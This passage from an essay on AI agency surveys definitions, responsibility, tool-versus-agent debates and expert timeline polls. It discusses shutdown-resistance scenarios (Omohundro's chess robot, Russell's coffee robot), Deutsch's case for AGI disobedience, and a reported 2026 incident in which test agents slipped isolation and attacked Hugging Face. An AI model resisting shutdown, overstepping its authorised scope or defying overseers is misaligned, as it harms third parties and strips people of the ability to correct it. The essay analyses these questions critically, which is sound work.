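Other researchers have given up looking for a dividing line. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four features that tend to increase the agency of an algorithmic system, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in between.
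- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of producing a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, decides which results to open, reads the papers, follows up their references and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest. Handing over these steps saves the person from having to specify which papers are relevant, but as Chan and colleagues point out, it may also take away their control over that choice.

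Chan and colleagues model this on the relationship between a principal and an agent in economics. Someone who hires a builder describes the kitchen they want but not how to lay each pipe. The builder knows more about the work and may have different incentives, such as finishing early. Chan and colleagues use "agency" only in this sense, and only for algorithmic systems. They make no claim about consciousness or moral status.

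Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but only within the factory, and their actions affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but not agents, which is slightly inconsistent with a scale of agency that is supposed to have no cut-off.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions of their own, with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity rises as a system has to break a goal into more parts and balance them against each other, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems:

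| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles separate properties that the word "agent" combines. AlphaGo plays Go with superhuman skill but can affect nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than Waymo's car but far less able to hurt anyone directly. Adding up the rows would be misleading, because there is no basis for equating one level of autonomy with one level of generality.

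Some of the ratings are questionable. To rate efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments where a system can act on the world only through people, and physical environments. A program that deletes a company's customer records fits none of these, because the records are not a simulation, no person has to carry out the deletion, and the program touches no physical object in the ordinary sense. Much of what AI agents do now is of this kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their efficacy scale is only a starting point and needs refinement.

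They also suggest measuring goal complexity by how long people need for the same tasks, which is what METR's time horizons record. On this approach, METR already measures one component of agency. But a longer horizon need not mean more autonomy or efficacy, since a company can run a very capable model in a sealed test environment and approve every step.

The same model can also have quite different profiles depending on the tools its users connect to it. This gives some support to *Agents Without Agency*, in which Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. Anyone assessing how much agency a model has must at least ask what it can access and who supervises it.

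### Three systems compared

A thermostat, a recommender system and a coding agent show where these accounts differ. The recommender chooses which videos to show people, and its operator regularly retrains it to increase the time they spend watching. The coding agent is a language model that someone asks to fix a bug in a program. It reads the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

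| | Russell and Norvig | Kenton and colleagues | Jaeger | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent, with almost no autonomy | Agent only together with its designers | Not an agent | Very little agency: it acts directly but follows a fixed rule |
| Recommender | Agent | Agent only together with its retraining | Not an agent | Some agency: more if it plans beyond the next video |
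| Coding agent | Agent | Agent, if it notices and adjusts when commands have new effects | Not an agent | A good deal of agency on all four features |

The entries in the last column are judgements, since Chan and colleagues give no numerical scale.

The dispute about whether a thermostat is an agent is only about the meaning of the word "agent". Everyone agrees that a thermostat turns the heating on below a set temperature and that it would not adapt if it controlled a cooler instead.

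Much of the dispute about the coding agent is also about words. Jaeger does not deny that it can fix the fault, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that it made itself or chose its own purpose. But Jaeger also holds that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, because everything in their world is already explicit data. Anyone can test this claim about performance by giving a coding agent a vague customer complaint, such as "the page feels slow", and checking whether it identifies a sensible problem to solve. Kirgis's research agents did badly at judging which experiments were worth running, which gives Jaeger some support, but they did form sensible initial ideas from open questions.

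Chan and colleagues cite work showing that a recommender trained to predict what people like may shift their interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how its developers train it. Suppose a viewer would watch video A for 10 minutes today and, with their tastes unchanged, watch for another 10 minutes tomorrow. They would watch video B for only 8 minutes, but it would get them interested in a long series, so they would watch for 15 minutes tomorrow. A recommender trained to maximise today's viewing will choose A, while one trained to maximise the total over both days will choose B, because 23 minutes is more than 20.

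Suppose video B stops changing people's tastes, so that it leads to 10 minutes of viewing tomorrow instead of 15. Its total falls to 18, and after retraining, the two-day recommender switches to A. The one-day recommender chose A all along. By the test Kenton and colleagues propose, only the two-day system had been changing people's tastes as a way of increasing viewing. A regulator would want to know this whether or not the law called the recommender an agent, and the test can show it without anyone deciding whether software has intentions.

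Whether software could ever have intentions like a person's is also more than a question of definition, but nobody knows how to answer it. The answer depends partly on whether a computation can be the same thing as a mental state. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, believe the two are fundamentally different but concede that they have no decisive evidence.

### The charge that AI agency is a myth

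The historian Yuval Noah Harari says that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and calls it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this view wrong but increasingly dominant. Other critics object that calling AI an agent obscures which people are responsible for what it does.

On the website AI Myths, Daniel Leufer gives the example of headlines about AI designing cities. Researchers had in fact used machine learning to analyse a survey about which streets people find beautiful, and then to edit pictures of ugly streets to look more like the beautiful ones. The Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 Harmful Myths About AI* gives similar examples, such as "AI has developed a vaccine". Rehak argues that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that program, buy and use these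 systems for their own purposes.

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the failure to see all the people and decisions that an AI system depends on. They propose that "AI system" should refer to the software together with those people. A military drone may select targets by itself, for instance, but someone decided to build it that way, and someone decides when to launch it.

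The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a good example of what these critics fear. A headline reading "Algorithm discriminates against Black patients" would be accurate, but it would leave out that developers chose to predict cost instead of illness and that hospitals bought the algorithm. It had little agency by any standard except perhaps the textbook one, because people had decided in advance what would happen at each score.

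Chan and colleagues agree that loose talk about AI can mystify the technology and conceal human labour and responsibility. But they argue that agency in their sense is "not a myth", and that people who assume AI systems can't have it will not notice when they are handing over their own. They want researchers to examine AI agency precisely because it can hide who is responsible.

### How much designers control

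Chan and colleagues were responding to Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that designers control the behaviour of what they build. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that this behaviour can be unpredictable. A garden-watering robot that measures the soil will go wherever the soil is dry, and its owner may not know where that is. But they argue that a system's hardware and software limit what it can do. A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner may take an unexpected route across the floor, but it will not climb the wall. Similarly, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot learned racial slurs from users but did not learn to use internet banking.

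Johnson and Verdicchio apply this to a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, because it can't win games while off. They ask where the robot got a weapon and the instructions to use it. Someone would have had to supply parts that no chess player needs, and the instructions too, either directly or through machine learning.

This reply works for a chess robot but is weak for a coding agent, which needs permission to run commands on a computer, and often internet access, to be useful. The same commands that let it install a missing program could let it delete files or attack another computer. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only the components that made them useful. Designers set limits on a coding agent, but those limits still allow a vast number of actions that no designer considered. The phrase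 "through machine learning" also weakens the reply, because developers who train a model on millions of examples do not choose, or even know, everything it learns to do.

Designers control what a system has access to far better than they control what it does with that access. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people decide what access to give a system, but the system may then do things that nobody chose, as Chan and colleagues rightly argue. The two papers start from nearly the same description of AI. Johnson and Verdicchio define AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying how, which is almost exactly what Chan and colleagues call underspecification.

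### Who answers for the harm

The two sides are also closer on responsibility than the word "myth" suggests. In the Volkswagen fraud of 2015, software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that managers, engineers and software all contributed to the fraud and so shared in its agency, but that only the managers and engineers had intentions and could be responsible.

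Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI system and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and the system invents the same trick by itself. They would still hold people responsible. Investigators would ask whether the managers had insisted on a legal solution, and whether the system's developers had asked where it would be used. Johnson and Verdicchio see responsibility as a way of motivating people to behave well, so it belongs with those who can prevent the harm, and blaming the software would do no good.

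Chan and colleagues reach the same result without denying that the software is an agent. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee injures someone, even though the employee is clearly an agent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) go further and argue that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. That would not make the system a legal person or free the people behind it from responsibility.

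In the hardest version of the Volkswagen case, the managers demand a legal solution, the developers test for cheating, and the system still cheats in a way their tests miss. Negligence would be difficult to show, but the law could still make the company pay under strict liability, which applies even to those who took reasonable care. To prevent the next case, however, the company needs to know that its system can find an illegal solution nobody suggested, and a manager who thinks of the system as a simple tool is less likely to look for one.

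The critics still have reason to worry, because saying that agency leaves responsibility unchanged won't stop companies from claiming otherwise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had received wrong advice about a refund from the airline's chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal that heard the case understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. But Air Canada apparently thought the argument worth trying, and most people who get bad advice from a chatbot never go to a tribunal.

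There is little evidence on whether the word "agent" changes whom the public blames. Chan and colleagues cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) about fictional AI robots, in which people mostly held the developers morally responsible. This counts against the idea that people readily blame the machine, but the survey did not isolate the effect of wording. A better test would give two groups the same report of a wrongly refused loan, except that one version would say an AI agent refused it and the other would say a bank used software to refuse it. If readers of the "agent" version thought the bank owed less compensation, that would be good evidence for the critics' charge that the word shifts blame away from the organisations using these systems.

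Until someone runs such a test, writers can avoid the problem by naming the people as well as the software. "AI deletes customer records" leaves out the people involved, while "A company let its coding agent delete customer records without checking its work" describes what the software did and who should have stopped it.

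## Whether general ability brings agency

A chatbot can discuss law, cookery and physics, but it does nothing until somebody types a question. Companies turn the same kind of model into an agent by giving it a task, access to a computer, and permission to continue until it finishes. Today's systems can therefore have general ability without agency. Researchers disagree about whether this could also be true of a system as general as a person, and about whether companies would want such a system. These are separate questions, because someone can think a fully general tool is possible and still expect companies to choose agents instead.

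### Tools and colleagues

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, a version of his essay for *Possible Minds*, Dennett (2019) accepts that engineers could in principle build artificial people but sees no reason to do it, because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and a tool has no rights to respect or feelings to hurt. In Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* he adds that a drive to exist and to beat others is not crucial to what AI can do, so designers can leave it out.

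Dennett says in his essay that the AI systems of 2019 were not agents, because nobody could influence them by giving them reasons. This test is much stricter than his older account, the intentional stance, by which even a chess program counts as an agent. The same system could therefore be a tool according to the essay and an agent according to the older account.

Dennett once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Prison would barely inconvenience a robot that broke its promise, and dismantling it would achieve little if somebody had kept a copy of the software. He concludes that a machine with so little to lose can't make a credible promise.

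He expects that keeping AI as a tool will take political and legal effort, because people readily treat anything that talks as a person. He wants companies to be liable if they encourage users to trust a system more than it deserves. He also wants people who operate powerful systems to need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and to earn it by showing they can find a system's gaps and weaknesses.

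Dennett discussed this with the philosopher David Chalmers in Brooklyn in March 2019, and Brockman published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019). Dennett had compared such tools to Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. Tesla had already added a button that let its cars follow the suggested route themselves, though not on ordinary city streets. Chalmers expected armies and financial traders to let machines act on their own too, because people would be too slow to keep up with them.

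Dennett replied that if market pressure did lead to genuinely autonomous AI, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". He wasn't afraid yet, because he thought turning a system like Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a thousand engineers put in ten person-centuries every year.

Russell sent in a question for the debate, asking whether there was a middle ground between conscious beings and tools, namely programs that pursue goals in the real world very competently without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way. This concedes a good deal, because those are the programs Russell worries about. Chalmers similarly said that, for questions of safety, having a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them was enough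 to make a system count as autonomous.

### Intelligence without ambition or malice

Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for Brockman's book, he describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Humans like to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, he argues, and engineers have no need to copy that part of human nature.

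Bostrom agrees that intelligence doesn't determine goals, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He expects a machine to seek power only as a means to some other end. Pinker's argument therefore works well against films about resentful robots but doesn't address Bostrom's main worry.

Pinker has a separate reply to that worry. He finds it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the world without testing it, or that a machine able to work out how to rewire brains would misunderstand a simple request. In his view, interpreting what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers can't forget to install them. He also points out that advanced societies have become very good at safety. Deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the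 first half of the twentieth century.

He has been largely right about understanding, since language models usually grasp what a request means. But a system can understand a request and still do something else. A student who works out what examiners reward may practise exam technique instead of learning the subject, even though they know the teacher wanted them to learn it. Training that rewards high scores could have the same effect on a machine.

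Brooks made a different argument in a 2014 blog post, "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". He thought people worried about AI because they confused recent advances with the much harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and that robots using it would be useful tools. He assumed that a machine would have to intend harm to be dangerous, and he thought no machine was likely to have such intentions for centuries. The philosopher John Searle went further in a review of *Superintelligence*, arguing that computers have no real motivation because they are not conscious.

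*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, objects that Bostrom's scenario involves no malice. It quotes Russell's answer to Brooks and others, which says the main concern is a machine's ability to make "high-quality decisions", meaning its ability to choose the actions that best achieve the objective its designers specified. If that objective leaves out something people care about, the best plan may sacrifice it completely.

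Suppose a program controls 100 units of water a day at a dam. Each unit that goes through the turbines produces one unit of electricity, and a nearby town needs 20 units for drinking. A program that maximises electricity will send all 100 units through the turbines and leave the town with none. If the operators require it to supply the town first, it will produce 80 units of electricity. Neither outcome requires the program to have feelings about the town. Pinker could fairly reply that the operators would notice such a mistake in the first test. They would find a mistake much harder to notice if the objective left out one of a hundred things they cared about and only an unusual plan would affect that thing.

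MIRI's reply refutes the claim that a machine has to be conscious or malicious to be dangerous. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can destroy an aircraft without having any feelings about it. But the reply doesn't show that a machine with very general abilities would pursue goals at all.

### A collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could become fully general without any single general agent. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job. A translation service, for example, might need a great deal of knowledge about the world, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Gaining power or resisting shutdown would not help it translate. Other services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing until it covered every task people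 wanted done.

The difficulty is who coordinates the services. Developing a medicine takes chemistry, clinical trials, legal advice and manufacturing, and either a manager or another program has to decide what to do when a trial fails. If a manager decides, the services are still tools. But a program in that role would pursue a goal over several years and direct all the other services, which would make it an agent by most definitions in use. Drexler has shown that general ability does not require such a program, but a company might still prefer one to a manager.

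Bruiger (2021) argues in *The Value Alignment Problem* that many limited-purpose tools would be safer than a single agent. The agent would be easier to use, because the user only has to tell it what they want, but harder to build safely, because its programmers have to make its values agree with people's.

Developers have only partly followed Drexler's design. They use the same large model for translation, programming and legal questions, so the parts are much less narrow than he imagined. But many of the jobs people give these models are bounded, as he recommends, and end when the model returns an answer.

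### When a tool has to search

Bostrom discusses four forms that a superintelligence might take in *Superintelligence*. They differ in how much they leave to people.

| Form | What it does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | What to ask, and whether to act on the answer |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Which command to give |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for orders | The aims, before it starts |
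| Tool | Performs a function, as ordinary software does, with no goal of its own | When to use it, and what to do with the result |

Today's coding agents are most like genies, though far less capable than Bostrom's. The boundaries are also less firm than they appear in the table. A company that carries out every plan its oracle proposes, without checking any of them, has in effect turned the oracle into a genie.

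A tool looks like the safest kind of system, and Bostrom accepts that ordinary software works well as one. Its programmers work out how to solve a problem, and the program follows their method. A general system would also have to solve problems that its programmers could not. One way is to search, generating many possible solutions, scoring each by some criterion and keeping the best. The best-scoring solution may include steps that nobody intended, even if the program doesn't want anything.

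Bostrom gives the example of researchers who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, without a component that seemed essential. The search found a circuit that worked, although the researchers at first thought it shouldn't. The circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers in the laboratory, and amplified them. The researchers had specified the output they wanted but had not thought to forbid getting it from other computers.

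This was harmless because the search could only rearrange a circuit. A far more powerful search for ways to cure a disease or win a contract could turn up plans to deceive people or take over computers, and those plans might score well. The search might also obtain more computing power to improve its chances of success. Bostrom therefore suggests that it may be better to build agents on purpose than to let agent-like behaviour "emerge spontaneously and haphazardly" from powerful searches.

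*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* rejects the idea that a narrow system could turn into a general agent on its own. It compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map helps a traveller reach a destination but doesn't provide one. Its main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and other board games. The paper argues that AlphaZero wants to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches in general, or it would try to persuade people to play against it.

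The paper attributes the difference to productive desires, which can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive. Combined with the belief that there is lettuce nearby, for example, it produces a desire to eat the lettuce. AlphaZero's desire can produce only narrower ones, such as a desire to move a particular pawn. However good the program becomes at chess, it will never acquire a desire to make paperclips, because none of its existing desires could produce one.

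This seems right about AlphaZero, but it is much less reassuring for language models. The paper concedes that natural selection gave animals broad desires, but replies that selection was an external pressure, not something the animals did to themselves. Training is also an external pressure, in which developers reward models for succeeding at a huge variety of tasks. Users then supply an aim in ordinary words, such as "get this program working". That aim can direct behaviour in many situations, so it is productive by the paper's definition.

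The paper also considers a machine whose goal is to produce iron, and which plans to clear away towns after learning there is ore beneath them. It argues that nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, because only someone who wanted a general agent would do so. Many companies now want general agents. The argument is therefore good evidence that agency doesn't appear automatically as ability grows, and it makes developers' choices more important.

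### The cost of keeping a person involved

Developers have a strong financial reason to choose agents. Suppose a coding agent fixes a fault in 60 actions that take five seconds each, for a total of five minutes. If an engineer has to spend 30 seconds approving each action, the job takes 35 minutes and occupies the engineer for 30 of them. A company whose competitors skip the approvals will be tempted to skip them too. As the agent improves, the engineer will find fewer mistakes and may start approving actions without reading them.

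The company could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records. If four of the 60 actions are like this, the job takes seven minutes. This gives up most of the separation that Dennett wanted, but a person still makes the most important decisions, with little delay. It depends on somebody identifying those actions in advance, and on the agent respecting the limits.

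It would work less well for Chalmers's military example. When an incoming missile leaves only a few seconds to respond, even one approval may take too long, and each side has to assume that the other has removed the delay. Dennett's proposals for licensing and liability could discourage ordinary companies from skipping approvals by making them pay for whatever goes wrong, but would do little to restrain an army at war.

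### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell expects developers to build agents and wants to change what the agents aim at. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says that AI has always operated within a "standard model", in which designers give a system a fixed objective to optimise. He raised concerns about this model in *Possible Minds* too. He thinks it will become less workable as AI becomes more general, because people can't specify complete and correct objectives for the real world.

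Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) sets out Stuart Russell's three principles for designing machines: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them mainly from human behaviour.

A simple calculation shows why uncertainty could make a machine defer to people. Suppose a machine has a plan worth 10 points to its owner if the owner would like the result, and minus 20 if not. The machine can go ahead, switch itself off, or ask the owner, who will either approve the plan or stop it. Doing nothing is worth zero.

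| | Value of going ahead | Value of switching off | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 60 percent sure the owner would like it, owner always judges correctly | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Machine 60 percent sure, owner wrong a quarter of the time | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Machine 95 percent sure, owner wrong a quarter of the time | 8.5 | 0 | 6.9 |

In the first row, asking is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points, because the owner approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Asking is still the best choice when the owner makes some mistakes. But in the last row, the machine does better by going ahead, because it trusts its own estimate more than the owner's judgement. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but dangerous if it has learned the wrong idea of what people want.

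Russell's machine would still be an agent, but it would have a reason to accept correction. The calculation shows that this reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, so designers would have to make sure it stayed uncertain about the right things. They would also have to infer preferences from the behaviour of people who often act against their own interests.

Bruiger questions the premise that a machine with a goal would resist shutdown. Russell's example is a robot that disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee while off. Bruiger objects that the robot would also need an instruction to let nothing obstruct its task. That is a reasonable objection to treating resistance as automatic, but nobody would have to write the instruction. Training that rewards finished tasks and gives no reward for stopping could have the same effect.

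### Deutsch's disobedient person

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks general intelligence does bring agency, and that this is a reason to give it freedom. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), another essay from *Possible Minds*, he uses AGI to mean a program that can create explanations as people do. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He argues that goals are ideas too, so a program that can't criticise its own goals isn't fully thinking. He concludes that an AGI would be a person, able to disobey.

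Deutsch's main example is chess. He says that programmers have improved chess programs by increasingly restricting the search to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose a more interesting move over a winning one, invent another game or refuse to play. He concludes that the methods that improve AI lead away from AGI. Deutsch and Siskin put it more bluntly in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, where they list among the points of Deutsch's talk that AI is "the opposite of AGI".

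Deutsch also disagrees with Dennett about punishment. A copy needs hardware to run on, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy. Courts could reduce its resources by fining it. Deutsch also says that fear of punishment is not the main reason people keep their promises, and that a society where it was could not work. This is the stronger reply, though it assumes that an AGI would acquire moral values from the people who raised it.

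Deutsch compares building an AGI that can't help playing chess to raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life. He thinks such a being would be entitled to rebel, and that people should avoid an uprising by giving AGIs full rights. His view implies that a machine designed to serve human preferences, as Russell proposes, would either not be an AGI or be a person who had been wronged. But if he is wrong, giving rights to a machine with badly chosen goals could remove the last means of correcting it.

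Deutsch admits that his theory is hard to test. He illustrates the problem with a school examination in disobedience that gives extra credit to pupils who don't turn up. He also wrote that developers would have to stop training programs towards testable objectives if they wanted AGI. Yet they have continued, and Astra learned the rules of games it had never seen. Deutsch could answer that Astra did not choose to play them. The failures of AI research agents also fit his view that thinking requires more than meeting a set criterion. He said of ChatGPT, "It never was intelligent," after trying the earlier models 3.5 and 4, as Naval records in *The Deutsch Files I*.

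Deutsch does not think that a machine devoted to a single goal would be very dangerous, because restricting its creativity to that goal would make it worse at overcoming unexpected difficulties. This claim about how capable such machines can be is relevant to systems that he would not call intelligent.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack computer systems broke into Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the roughly 1,200 agents in the test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR investigated and concluded, in findings published in August, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

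The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

The faulty set-up explains much of the harm. The agents should not have been able to communicate or reach an outside company, but they could do both, and OpenAI did not stop them in time. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, whatever the agents were trying to do. The test also asked for hacking, so their hacking was less surprising than it would be from an agent working on a company's accounts. Some of them may even have thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise, which would be a factual mistake rather than a sign of an unwanted goal.

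But a gap in the isolation does not explain why hundreds of agents used it. If METR is right, they took steps nobody had requested because those steps helped them learn about the scoring. This resembles what Bostrom expected from a powerful search, where any action can become part of a plan if it improves the result. It also counts against Deutsch's expectation that systems with narrow goals will cope badly with obstacles. It doesn't support the fear that AI will want to dominate people, which Pinker criticised. Nor was it disobedience in Deutsch's sense, since the agents hadn't rejected the aim of doing well in the test.

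The number 700 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The agents were exchanging messages, so their decisions were not independent, and one agent's plan could have spread to hundreds of others. METR's conclusion about their purpose is an inference. A model's written reasoning can help explain its behaviour, but it isn't always an accurate record of what caused it.

Researchers could test METR's explanation by repeating the exercise in a sealed simulation and telling half the agents exactly how the scoring works. If only the uninformed agents attacked the simulated company, they would probably be doing it to find out about the scoring. If both groups attacked it equally often, METR's explanation would look doubtful. This applies the test Kenton and colleagues proposed for identifying agents.

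A single incident also can't show how often agents overstep their limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent of runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between 4 and 14 percent. Most runs contained no such action, so the system did not always overstep when it pursued a goal. But at that rate, a business that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would have about 80 to investigate. The count doesn't measure harm, because reading the wrong file and attacking another company would each count as one action.

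In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a better example of Pinker's point that engineers test a technology before they use it. OpenAI found a problem and gave up a release that would probably have earned it money, so commercial pressure does not always lead a company to release a model.

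The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, which shows the limits of Pinker's reassurance. He assumed that testing comes before the danger. Agents that can act on real computers can cause harm during the test itself, so developers need to secure tests as carefully as finished products.

OpenAI also held back one model without abandoning agents, and the original Astra remained on sale. Dennett's tools are still possible, and people use AI as a tool every day when they ask a question and decide for themselves what to do with the answer. But companies also sell agents because customers want the work done, and customers usually delegate tasks to avoid supervising every step.

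## How far expert dates can be trusted

Dennett and Ng were not yet worried about very advanced AI, partly because they thought it was far away. Since at least 1972, researchers have asked experts when human-level AI will arrive, and the answers within a single poll can differ by more than a century. Human-level AI has never arrived, so there are no earlier cases to compare these dates with, but readers can check who answered, how the question was worded, and how the answers have changed.

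### Ford's eighteen guesses

At the end of *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford gives the results of what he calls a "very informal" survey. Five of his 23 interviewees declined to name a year. The other 18 guessed 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two), 2188 and 2200. The mean is 2099 and the median is 2093.

Neither figure describes the group well. Four people expected human-level AI by 2040, and their guesses average 2036. Nobody chose a year between 2040 and 2068, and the remaining 14 guesses average 2118. Someone who read only that Ford's experts expected AGI in 2099 would not know that more than a fifth of those who answered expected it within 22 years.

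Suppose the four early guessers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and the other 14 gave it 5 percent. The group's average probability would be 15 percent ((4 × 50 + 14 × 5) ÷ 18). By Bostrom's argument, that is easily enough to start preparing, even though the group's average date is almost 60 years after 2040.

A mean is also sensitive to extreme answers. If Brooks had said 3000 instead of 2200, the mean would have risen to 2144, while the median would have stayed at 2093.

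The guesses look rough, too. Eight of the 18 are exactly 50, 100 or 150 years after the interviews, and another five are other multiples of ten years. People who had calculated a date from trends in computing or data would not arrive at round numbers so often. An expert who says "a hundred years" may mean little more than that they can't foresee it happening.

Ford remarked that his mean date of 2099 was pessimistic compared with other surveys, most of which clustered between 2040 and 2050. Those surveys reported medians, but Ford's median is nearly as late as his mean, so this difference explains little of the gap. A better reason to doubt the contrast is that many of those surveys were several years old. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the group updated until 2024, gives a median of 2061 for a 2016 poll of machine learning researchers and 2074 for a 2018 poll at AI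 conferences. The dates from Ford's group were still later, but by about 20 or 30 years instead of 50.

### The larger polls

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to take a poll on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 170 (31 percent) replied.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
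| People at two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 |

Across all respondents, the median date was 2022 for a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance.

The 2040 figure depends heavily on people from the AGI conferences, who received a fifth of the invitations but sent 42 percent of the replies and were the most optimistic about timing. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for the 50 percent date, but 28 did for the 90 percent date, so counting them would probably push the 90 percent date beyond 2075.

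AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers nearly the same question four times, so its polls are more useful for tracking changes of opinion. The median year for a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that answers from December 2024 moved the median to 2042. AI Impacts did not publish those answers until September 2026. Portfolio also gives 2059, not 2060, for the 2022 survey.

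The date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years between two polls fourteen months apart. AI Impacts called those months "eventful", and they included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, so part of the change could come from a different mix of respondents.

Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are made. If experts did only this, the expected wait would stay the same from year to year. But it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the respondents were reacting to something, though they did not necessarily adjust by the right amount.

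The respondents were also very unsure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 poll of 2,778 participants. Its median dates were 2027 for a 10 percent chance and 2186 for a 90 percent chance, a range of 159 years. Quoting only 2047, the date for a 50 percent chance, leaves out this uncertainty.

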